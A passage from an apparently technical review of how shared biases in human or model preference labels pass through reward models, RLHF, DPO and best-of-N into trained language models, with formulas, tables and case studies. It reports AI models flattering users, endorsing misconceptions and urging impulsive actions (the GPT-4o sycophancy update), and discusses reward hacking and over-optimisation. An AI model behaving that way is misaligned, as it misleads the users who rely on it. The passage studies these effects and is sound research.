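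The rise in average reward is a better guide. For the optimal policy, this rise equals $s^2/\lambda$, so the multiplier is $\exp(\Delta r\times\text{rise}/s^2)$. A developer can calculate both the rise and $s$ from reward scores. In the running example, a rise of 3 standard deviations would give a split of about 59:41.

Putting a nominal $\lambda$ into the odds rule can overstate how much a run has changed the policy, because some runs stay close to the reference policy. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), policies trained with a well-tuned KL penalty moved away from the reference at first, then slowed and stayed close to it. The largest model, Pythia 6.9B, diverged only slightly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also limit the rule to the ideal optimum, and note that nobody has measured the size of the effect in deployed systems.

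Repeated training, however, can enlarge the bias. If each round measures its KL penalty from the policy that the previous round produced, the multipliers compound. Five rounds, each with the divergence of best-of-16, would shift an even split to about 76:24, provided that every new batch of labels has the same lean and the other variation in reward stays the same. The divergence within each round would be modest, so a developer who checked only that could miss the cumulative shift.

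### Which features become more common?

The odds rule needs validating and plain responses to have reward distributions of the same shape. Shapira and colleagues drop that assumption and ask when optimisation makes any feature more common. With $f(y)$ again 1 for a response that has the feature and 0 otherwise, their Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the feature's share for a single prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(f,\,e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

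Under the optimal policy, the share of responses with the feature is the average of $f\,e^{r/\lambda}$ over the reference policy's responses, divided by $Z(x)$, which is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the same responses. Subtracting the original share leaves the covariance of $f$ and $e^{r/\lambda}$, divided by $Z(x)$. A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when the reference policy's responses with that feature have a larger average weight $e^{r/\lambda}$ than those without it.

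For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance has a simpler form. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the reference policy's responses with the feature, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ among them, and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Then

$$\text{change in share}=\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

The feature becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The product $\varphi(1-\varphi)$ is largest when the reference policy shows the feature half the time and falls to zero as $\varphi$ approaches 0 or 1, so optimisation changes the feature's frequency less near either extreme. The table applies the running example's reward difference to five reference policies.

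| Share before training | After, at the divergence of best-of-16 | After, at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 12% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

Two developers could therefore train on the same biased labels and see quite different changes in their models. Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy can increase only slightly when the reference policy is so confident in what it knows that the user's opinion doesn't affect its answers.

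Even with this protection, a small rise in percentage points, from 1% to 3.2%, more than triples the number of affected responses, which matters if the feature is dangerous. The protection also fails under very strong optimisation. At $\lambda=0.01$ the multiplier is about 165,000, enough to raise a feature's frequency from 1% to 99.9%.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation, meaning a large $\lambda$. The exponential $e^{r/\lambda}$ is then close to $1+r/\lambda$, and the change in share is approximately

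$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)\,T}{\lambda}$$

where $T$ is the reward tilt. In this regime only the average rewards matter, so the sign of the tilt determines the direction of the change. With a perfect fit, the sign of the mixed-pair statistic determines the tilt in turn, which links the annotators' choices to the policy's behaviour. For the running example, the approximation gives a 56% share at the divergence of best-of-16, the same as the exact answer. At $\lambda=0.1$ it gives 80% instead of 77%.

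The theorem guarantees this only for some range of weak optimisation, which may be narrow. It also concerns the average over a set of prompts, so a policy could become more sycophantic about medicine and less so about history while its overall rate stayed the same.

### Rare high rewards can reverse the direction

Under strong optimisation, a few very high rewards can affect the policy more than the average reward does. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where all responses with the feature earn a reward of 1, while nearly all the others earn 0 and a small fraction earn much more. Suppose the feature is agreement with a user's mistake, and one correction in a hundred is so clear and tactful that it earns a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.05. If the model initially agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees about 60% of the time at $\lambda=2$, 52%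 at $\lambda=1$ and 3% at $\lambda=0.5$. Mild optimisation therefore makes the model more sycophantic, but strong enough optimisation makes it less so by shifting probability to the excellent corrections.

Optimisation can also increase agreement when the average tilt is against it. In the earlier example, nine in ten agreeing responses narrowly beat a correction, and the tenth, about a dangerous dose of a drug, almost always lost. The average tilt was slightly negative, but training reduces agreement only when $\lambda$ is above about 10, which is hardly any optimisation. At $\lambda=1$, a policy that began by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing about 57% of the time. It has nearly stopped recommending dangerous doses, but it endorses harmless misconceptions more often.

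To predict the effect of strong optimisation, a developer therefore needs to know which responses the reward model scores highest, as well as its average bias. The highest-scoring responses are harder to identify than the average bias is to measure, because they are rare in any sample from the reference policy and may be unlike anything the annotators judged.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N doesn't change the policy's weights, but it favours the same sort of response. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. A response wins if all the other $N-1$ draws score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each response by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. From this, Theorem 3 gives the change in a feature's share:

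$$N\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(f,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

In best-of-$N$ sampling with $N=16$, a response that scores higher than 90% of the others becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. No response becomes more than 16 times as likely. A feature that appears in 1% of responses can reach at most 15%, because about 85% of the time none of the 16 draws has it.

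Unlike the optimal policy under a KL penalty, best-of-N uses only the ranking of rewards, so rescaling them doesn't change which response it selects. Applied directly to the running example with $s=1$, it gives a ratio of about 55:45, slightly lower than the optimal policy gives at the same divergence.

Because best-of-N selects by rank, its effect on a bias depends on how much rewards for a prompt vary for other reasons. If validating and plain responses to a prompt were equally common and had equal rewards apart from the 0.12 bonus for validation, best-of-16 would return a plain response only when all 16 draws were plain, or once in 65,536 attempts. A KL penalty with the same $\lambda$ for every prompt would still multiply the odds of a validating response by the same modest factor. Best-of-N may therefore amplify a small bias most on prompts where many answers are about equally good, such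 as small talk, even if the bias seems minor on average.

### Tests with existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt on a prompt predicts which way behaviour will move. They started from the experiment described earlier, in which responses written on instruction to support the user had a higher average reward than accurate ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The questions came from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. The proportion of prompts with a tilt towards agreement was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

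The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-$N$ on responses from a different language model, a version of Llama 3 that had not yet gone through RLHF. As $N$ grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether average scores for responses written to order would predict the selection among another model's natural responses. No experiment of this kind could refute Theorem 3, because it is an exact identity. But the prediction could have failed if rare high scores had reversed the direction, or if the tilt had reflected only the tone of the responses written to order. The prediction held, which suggests that neither problem dominated on these prompts.

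Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the same Llama model trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the original on the full set of prompts. This fits the theory less well, since most prompts had a tilt towards correction. The prompts that favoured agreement may have had larger tilts, or the original model may have been more evenly split between agreeing and correcting on them. The trained model may also have learned from a reward model whose tilts differed from those they measured.

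All of these tests start with reward models that are already trained, so they provide evidence only for the step from reward to behaviour. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would cancel the increase in agreement, but they do not test it.

### Over-optimisation

Reward models also make mistakes that none of their annotators made, and optimisation exploits those too. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 by using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and treating its scores as the truth. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against the second model. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the second model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar deterioration outside reinforcement learning,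 in DPO and in methods that select among finished responses.

Over-optimisation arises because the learned reward model departs from the source of its labels, whereas a shared bias is already in that source. If the gold model itself gave validating responses higher scores, its score would rise as the policy became more validating, and the change would look like an improvement in the experiment.

More data also affects the two problems differently. Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no simple rule for its effect. In the model Aouad and colleagues propose, the best achievable improvement grows with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Optimising beyond roughly $\log M$ nats brings no further improvement and risks over-optimisation.

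They tested the rule using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97–99% of its variation when the labels were exact. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The pattern also held when random errors changed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. Those errors were independent, so the experiment doesn't cover a bias that all annotators share.

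Under this rule, a developer with more labels can optimise harder without over-optimising, but harder optimisation enlarges any bias in the labels. If the developer sets the divergence to exactly $\log M$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it from 6.9 to 13.8 nats and moves the running example's split from 61:39 to 65:35. The increase in bias is small because the logarithm grows slowly, but under the ordinary view of annotation error, the extra labels should have reduced the bias.

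### Preference collapse

At the extreme, optimisation can turn a narrow majority preference into near-uniform behaviour. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In their simplest case, 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A perfectly accurate reward model gives the first response a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty always produces that response.

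The KL penalty prevents this total collapse but does not preserve the annotators' split. For two responses, the policy matches the annotators only if $\lambda=1$ and the reference policy gave both equal probability. A smaller $\lambda$ exaggerates the majority. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which 55% of people think raising the minimum wage is the best way to reduce inequality, while 20%, 15% and 10% favour three alternatives. If the reference policy gave all four answers equal probability, then under the odds rule at $\lambda=0.1$ the policy would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

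*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that the training objective causes this concentration, whichever algorithm the developer uses. A better optimiser would only reach the concentrated policy more reliably.

A lopsided reference policy can also produce collapse. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can make the optimal policy write it. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one response was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more balanced. They suspect that response length causes the imbalance, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer. The imbalance is therefore weak evidence that a policy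 ignores minority views. Any particular long answer is improbable, but the policy may still write long answers often because there are vastly more of them than short ones. The share of responses with a given feature is a better measure of behaviour than the probability of any single text.

Slocum and colleagues found more direct signs of lost variety when they trained Mistral-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same relationship to the patient. Annotators probably didn't care much about either, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a slight preference in the labels from tendencies already in the original model.

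Exaggerating the majority's preference isn't always harmful. If annotators disagree only because some of them misclick, a policy that always writes the majority's choice removes their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their models did worse when training preserved too much variety. But the odds rule applies equally to a well-founded preference for accuracy and to a shared taste for validation, so optimisation cannot strengthen only the preferences developers want.

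Both groups of researchers propose objectives that reward variety directly. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into a part that keeps the policy varied and a part that keeps it close to the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues replace most of the penalty with a reward for variety, which reduced their measure of mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Dropping the reference policy entirely made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text. In the running example, a perfect match between the policy and the reward model would return the policy from 77:23 to 53:47. It would still be 3 points from an even split, because that bias is in the preferences these methods are designed to preserve.

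## Has a bias been followed from labels to a trained model?

Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model. To show that a particular bias has done so, a researcher has to measure it in the labels, train a model on those labels, and compare the model's behaviour before and after. Ideally, the researcher also trains a second model on the same labels with the bias removed. Finding the same bias in a set of labels and in a finished model isn't enough, because both could have picked it up from somewhere else. Most of the research on this question covers only some of these steps and infers the rest.

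### DPO on planted and real biases

Ferrara and colleagues come closest to following a bias all the way from labels to a trained model. Their first experiment uses the signed responses described earlier, 7,177 pairs built from the public dataset UltraFeedback. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two responses differ only in the name. The 60 simulated annotators supplied four votes per pair. All three classes of annotators favoured women's names but were divided on race. Before DPO, the reference policy used each group of names about equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from preference training.

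The second experiment uses real people's choices from MultiPref. After dropping ties, the researchers had 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. They trained two models on each dataset, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

| Feature | Lean (log-odds) | 0.5B model, before and after DPO | 8B model, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | about 1 (planted) | 50% → 96% | 47% → 97% |
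| Name associated with Black people | 0.70 (in the votes) | 52% → 99% | 52% → 99% |
| Length of answer | 0.99 | 289 → 385 tokens | 310 → 378 tokens |
| Markdown | 0.98 | 58% → 62% | 56% → 57% |

Every step can be traced in the experiment on names, because Ferrara and colleagues chose the biases, generated the votes from them, and measured the result directly from the probabilities the policy gave to each name. No real annotators took part, so the experiment is evidence about DPO and not about people. A name in a signature may also be unusually easy to learn, since the model can change it without changing anything else in the answer.

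The shift is large, but much smaller than it would be under the optimal policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds rule would multiply the odds of a woman's name by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The actual multiplier in the small model was about 27. Training moved that model roughly 8 nats from the reference over an average answer. At that divergence, the formula from the previous section (with $s = 1$) predicts 98% for a lean of 1 and 94% for a lean of 0.70, compared with the observed 96% and 99%. The predictions are about the right size but in the wrong order, so something besides the strength of the lean must also affect how far a feature spreads. For the running example's lean of 0.12, the same calculation gives a split of about 62:38.

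In MultiPref, the researchers observed both the annotators' bias towards longer answers and the lengthening of the trained model's answers. The claim that the bias caused the lengthening is partly an inference, but a fairly good one. When they adjusted DPO for this bias and trained on the same labels, about half of the lengthening disappeared. The other half could come from bias that the adjustment missed, from longer answers that really were better, or from DPO itself. A method called SamPO treats some of DPO's lengthening as a flaw in the algorithm, although its correction did not shorten the answers in these runs.

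The 96 extra tokens may also understate the labels' effect. Ferrara and colleagues built the MultiPref reference policy by fine-tuning on the responses that most annotators had chosen. Those were often the longer ones, so the model had probably learned some of the annotators' taste before DPO began.

The Markdown result in the table shows that the strength of a preference in the labels did not predict how much the model's writing changed. Annotators favoured Markdown as strongly as length, but DPO lengthened the small model's answers by a third while increasing their use of Markdown only slightly, by less than the uncertainty across training runs. The preference for Markdown did affect the policy's implicit reward, which DPO fits to the labels in place of a reward model's score. On new pairs, this reward predicted annotators' choices about 7 percentage points better when only one response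 used Markdown than when both or neither did. Formatted answers also tend to be longer, so length may account for part of this difference.

### A preference for familiar text

Chatbots tend to repeat themselves, for example by telling the same few jokes about coffee. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this repetition to "typicality bias", a shared preference among annotators for familiar text. Psychology research supports the idea by showing that people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

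The researchers measure how typical a response is by the probability that a pretrained model gives it, and write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+q(x,y)+\text{noise}$$

Here $q$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then measured how strongly helpfulness ratings increased with typicality. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

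However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict than a muddled one, so some of the estimated lean could be a legitimate preference for good writing.

To get from the labels to the policy, Zhang and colleagues put this reward into the formula for the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\;e^{q(x,y)/\lambda}$$

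Among equally good responses, the last factor is constant, so training raises the reference probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\lambda$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the power is 6.7. If two jokes are equally funny but the reference policy is twice as likely to tell the first as the second, the trained policy is about 100 times as likely to tell the first as the second.

That figure needs a large correction for longer text. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, the matching value of $\alpha$ is 0.57 divided by 200, which gives a power of about 1.03 and leaves the 2:1 ratio almost unchanged. The bias can still matter, because a story that is easier to predict by 0.1 nats per token gets 0.057 more reward, which multiplies its odds by about 1.8 at $\lambda=0.1$.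 But the strong sharpening applies only to answers of a word or two, and the estimate from HelpSteer's ratings of full responses may not hold for answers that short.

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy for finished models, a prompt that asks for several responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, it raised the variety of responses by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and it recovered about two thirds of the variety of a model before post-training. This is good evidence that the variety survives inside the model, but weak evidence that annotators' preference for typical text reduced it, because such a prompt might restore variety whatever the cause. They did not train a model on labels with that preference removed, so they observed the bias in the labels but only derived its effect on the policy.

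### Agreement with users

The best-known attempt to connect labels with behaviour concerns sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that several commercial assistants tended to agree with users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the team then analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Sharma and colleagues also optimised outputs against a preference model, which sometimes made the outputs agree more with users but become less truthful.

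Their study had evidence at every stage, but they could not trace an assistant's behaviour to the particular labels that had trained it. Responses in the preference data also differed in many features besides agreement. Optimisation increased sycophancy only in some cases, which later theory helps to explain.

Shapira and colleagues later tested the step from reward to behaviour, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that some of the preference for agreement in the labels was justified. No one yet seems to have trained a model twice on the same prompts, once with the original labels and once with the preference for agreeing with false claims removed. This would be a modest project for a small open model.

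### Overused words

When the use of "delve" and "intricate" rose suddenly in scientific abstracts, people suspected early on that annotators might be the cause. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and whose use in abstracts had spiked. It found human feedback a plausible source of the overuse but could not determine whether it was responsible, partly because companies disclose so little about training. Its results also hinted that people reacted differently to "delve", which was already notorious, than to the other words.

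The same two researchers then looked at both ends of the chain. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One was the pretrained model and the other had gone through instruction tuning and DPO. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51 times in the second's, an increase of more than eightyfold. (The first figure amounts to one or two occurrences, so the exact multiple means little.)

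Next they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators. Participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that the tuned model favoured, and the other contained few. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions for inattention and speed.

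This looks like a real case of the running example, a slight lean that training could enlarge, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. The headline test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also report a highly significant result from a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but that result comes from testing whether the share differs from zero. The relevant comparison is with 50%. Using the model's standard error of about 1.6 points, 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

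The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Participants preferred the word-heavy abstract in only 46.6% of the pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the other pairs. So participants, if anything, disliked the word with the largest increase. Juzek and Ward suggest that it may have stood out as a sign of AI writing, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

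The experiment observed a bias in preference labels and in a trained model, but the two may not be connected. Meta's annotators were not the people in the experiment, and the tuned model had also learned from worked examples, so DPO may not have caused the change in vocabulary. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from words to a construction, the emphatic self-correction "it's not X, it's Y". It calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source, but acknowledges that this is an inference from the research on words. It compares people's writing with tuned models' output, but does not test any model from before tuning.

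### Two cases from OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it explained that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

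Unlike the preference labels discussed so far, each of these ratings covers a single answer, usually to a prompt the user wrote, and users give one only if they choose to. If users are more likely to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the ratings contain a shared bias. OpenAI did not publish how strongly the ratings favoured agreement, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report, OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the model's sycophancy before release. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but they had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, people responded well to the update, possibly because they liked the sycophancy, and OpenAI released it.

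The news report *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* says that OpenAI had changed its use of memory and fresher data as well as the reward signal, and thought these changes together could have partly caused the sycophancy. The rollback reversed all of them at once, so it cannot show the effect of each. To measure those effects separately, OpenAI would have to train versions with each change alone and compare them, and it has published no such comparison. The case therefore documents a change in behaviour after a change in feedback, but the claim that one caused the other rests on OpenAI's own judgement.

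A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial habit, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", further back. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this use rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate per response was nearly 80 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

OpenAI compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only in the Nerdy condition. OpenAI later found many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than its predecessor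 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

This is an unusually clear record of a reward changing behaviour and of the behaviour spreading beyond the setting where it was rewarded. It does not trace the behaviour back to preference labels, because OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. Annotators may have enjoyed the metaphors, or a model may have judged them suitably playful.

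### When models supply the labels

The preference labels used in DPO record only which response won, so a bias in a model's labels should pass to the policy just as a bias in people's labels does. The names experiment demonstrates this in a limited way, since a formula produced all of its labels. There is less evidence about which biases real model annotators have and whether training passes them on.

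Some of these biases differ between models. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models of about 7 billion parameters label tweets that already had reference labels. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen instead flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. On abortion, all three models erred in the same direction. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but the models put that share between 28% and 44% and labelled too many tweets neutral.

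A developer who divided the work equally among the three models would get an estimate of 39% opposition, because all three err in the same direction. On hate speech, where the models differ, the combined estimate would be 63%, not the correct 43%, because two of the three overcount. The third, Zephyr, gave exactly 43%, but only because its missed cases and false alarms happened to balance. Kotte did not train a model on any of these labels, and labelling tweets is a different task from comparing responses.

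A model may also learn its annotators' taste and then apply it when labelling data for the next model, creating a loop. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this loop in two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each family from its pretrained base through fine-tuning on worked examples and then DPO. At every stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured how strongly each judge favoured the more predictable story when length was held fixed.

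The trained models wrote more predictably than their base models, but their preference for predictable stories barely grew when they judged which of two stories was better. The central estimates put the increase below 1 percentage point for every trained model. Because the data cover only ten writing prompts, they can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so some of this preference may come from pretraining.

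Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first. Length is therefore a better candidate for a loop than predictability. DPO on MultiPref produced longer answers, and a model that has become more sensitive to length could pass that sensitivity on through the labels it supplies. But Nik Khah and Bahreini did not train a new model on the judges' verdicts, so nobody has yet demonstrated the full loop. The models in both families are also small and old by current standards.

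The choice of judge may matter more than how the judge was trained. In the experiment described earlier, general-purpose models picked sycophantic rewrites far more often than people did, so a developer who replaces human annotators with such models could introduce a bias toward sycophancy that the annotators didn't have.

### Earlier training as a rival cause

For nearly all the behaviours in this section, a sceptic could object that the model already showed them before any annotator compared two responses. The names experiment avoids this objection because its reference policy started out balanced, but the evidence on predictable writing is much more open to it.

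Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how surprising each model's stories were to the pretrained base model of the other family. After fine-tuning on worked examples, surprise per token had fallen by 9% for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr. After DPO, the total reductions were 7% and 24%, so by this measure the whole change came before preference training. But by a second measure, stories from the DPO stage were considerably less surprising to OLMo-2's final model than those from the fine-tuning stage, so DPO seems to have kept moving the writing towards the family's own style.

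Other researchers also disagree about which stage is responsible. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite work in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either problem. These results may not conflict, since they depend heavily on what each study counts as variety.

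One strange example is a lighthouse keeper called Elias, who recurs in stories written by language models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, with prompts no more specific than "write a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker". "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

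The developer of OLMo, one of the four models, publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the pattern. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text and uncommon in the data for later training, where only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share of stories containing them rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as tracing the pattern to its source documents, but that goes too far, because Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency alone cannot explain why the words dominate. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice.

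Fine-tuning data and annotators are also not fully separate causes, because a habit that appears at the fine-tuning stage may have begun as somebody's preference. Developers may fine-tune on responses that annotators chose, as Ferrara and colleagues did with MultiPref, or on text from a model that an earlier reward had already shaped, as OpenAI did in the goblin case.

In the lighthouse case, Hamilton and Mimno counted the 11 words only in the responses that won their comparisons in the DPO data. The data are public, so anyone could count the words in the losing responses too. If they appear there just as often, the labels did not favour Elias, and the explanation is something else.

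## Why do the usual checks miss a shared bias?

Developers check their labels, reward models and finished models before release, but many of these checks compare annotators' choices with more choices from the same annotators, or with a model trained on those choices. A shared bias affects both sides of the comparison, so they can match closely even when both are wrong.

### How many labels would reveal a bias?

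If validating and plain responses are equally good, annotators should choose each about half the time, so a developer could simply count. Lee gives a rule for how many independent labels it takes to detect a departure from an even split. At the usual 5% significance level and 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting a departure that exists), a departure of $\delta$ requires about

$$n \;\approx\; \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\,\delta^2} \;\approx\; \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

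labels. The running example's 3-point shift therefore takes about 2,900 labels to detect. A test on only 1,000 would miss it slightly more than half the time.

If annotators work in $K$ clusters, the standard error of the measured share cannot fall below $\sqrt{\rho v/K}$, where $v$ is about 0.25, no matter how many labels each cluster supplies. A developer can therefore reliably detect only departures of at least 3.24 times this limit (1.96 plus 1.28).

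| Correlation within clusters, ρ | Smallest detectable departure with five clusters | Clusters needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.3 points | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 7.2 points | about 29 |
| 0.1 | 23 points | about 290 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the developer already knows how much clusters differ. Estimating this from only five clusters would raise the 23 points to about 30.

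Medical researchers face the same limit when they randomise whole clinics or villages. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) works through a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. Randomising individual women would take 385 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.07 within teams, the trial would need about 27 teams per arm (385 × 0.07) to reach that power, however many women each team had. With 20 teams, the smallest rise it could detect with the same power would be about 12 points.

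Lee also calculates how correlation between labels affects the number needed, treating all the labels as one cluster, which is the least favourable case. Detecting a 5-point departure takes 1,051 independent labels, or 1,174 labels with a correlation of 0.0001. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because a single cluster with correlation $\rho$ is never equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent labels, which is 1,000 here. Correlation has much less effect on detecting large departures. In Chatbot Arena comparisons with at least 200 votes, the median margin between two models is 32 points, which takes 26 independent labels to detect, or 34 labels with a correlation of 0.01.

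Lee then looked for correlation in real Chatbot Arena votes and found almost none, but the test had little chance of detecting any. Allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated increased the estimated uncertainty by less than 0.1% in nearly every comparison. For a given pair of models, though, more than 99.9% of prompts had only one vote, so there were almost no votes on the same prompt to compare. The test also grouped votes by prompt, so it cannot show whether votes from the same person, or from similar people, are correlated.

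The cluster limits apply to claims about people beyond the hired pool. Measuring how the pool itself chooses is much easier. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that adjusting for clustered sampling makes sense when the population of interest contains clusters missing from the sample. In one of their simulations, the sample covered all 100 clusters, and the usual adjustment made the standard errors far too large.

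A developer who only wants to know how its five vendors' annotators choose already has all the clusters, so about 2,900 randomly drawn labels are enough to detect a 3-point lean. The reward model will learn this same lean. But the result doesn't show whether these annotators differ from the wider public. If they choose the validating response 53% of the time, the public might choose it 47% or 60% of the time.

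### Agreement between annotators

Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels. Suppose two annotators independently compare the same two equally good responses, and each has probability $p$ of choosing the validating one. They agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2 \;=\; \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

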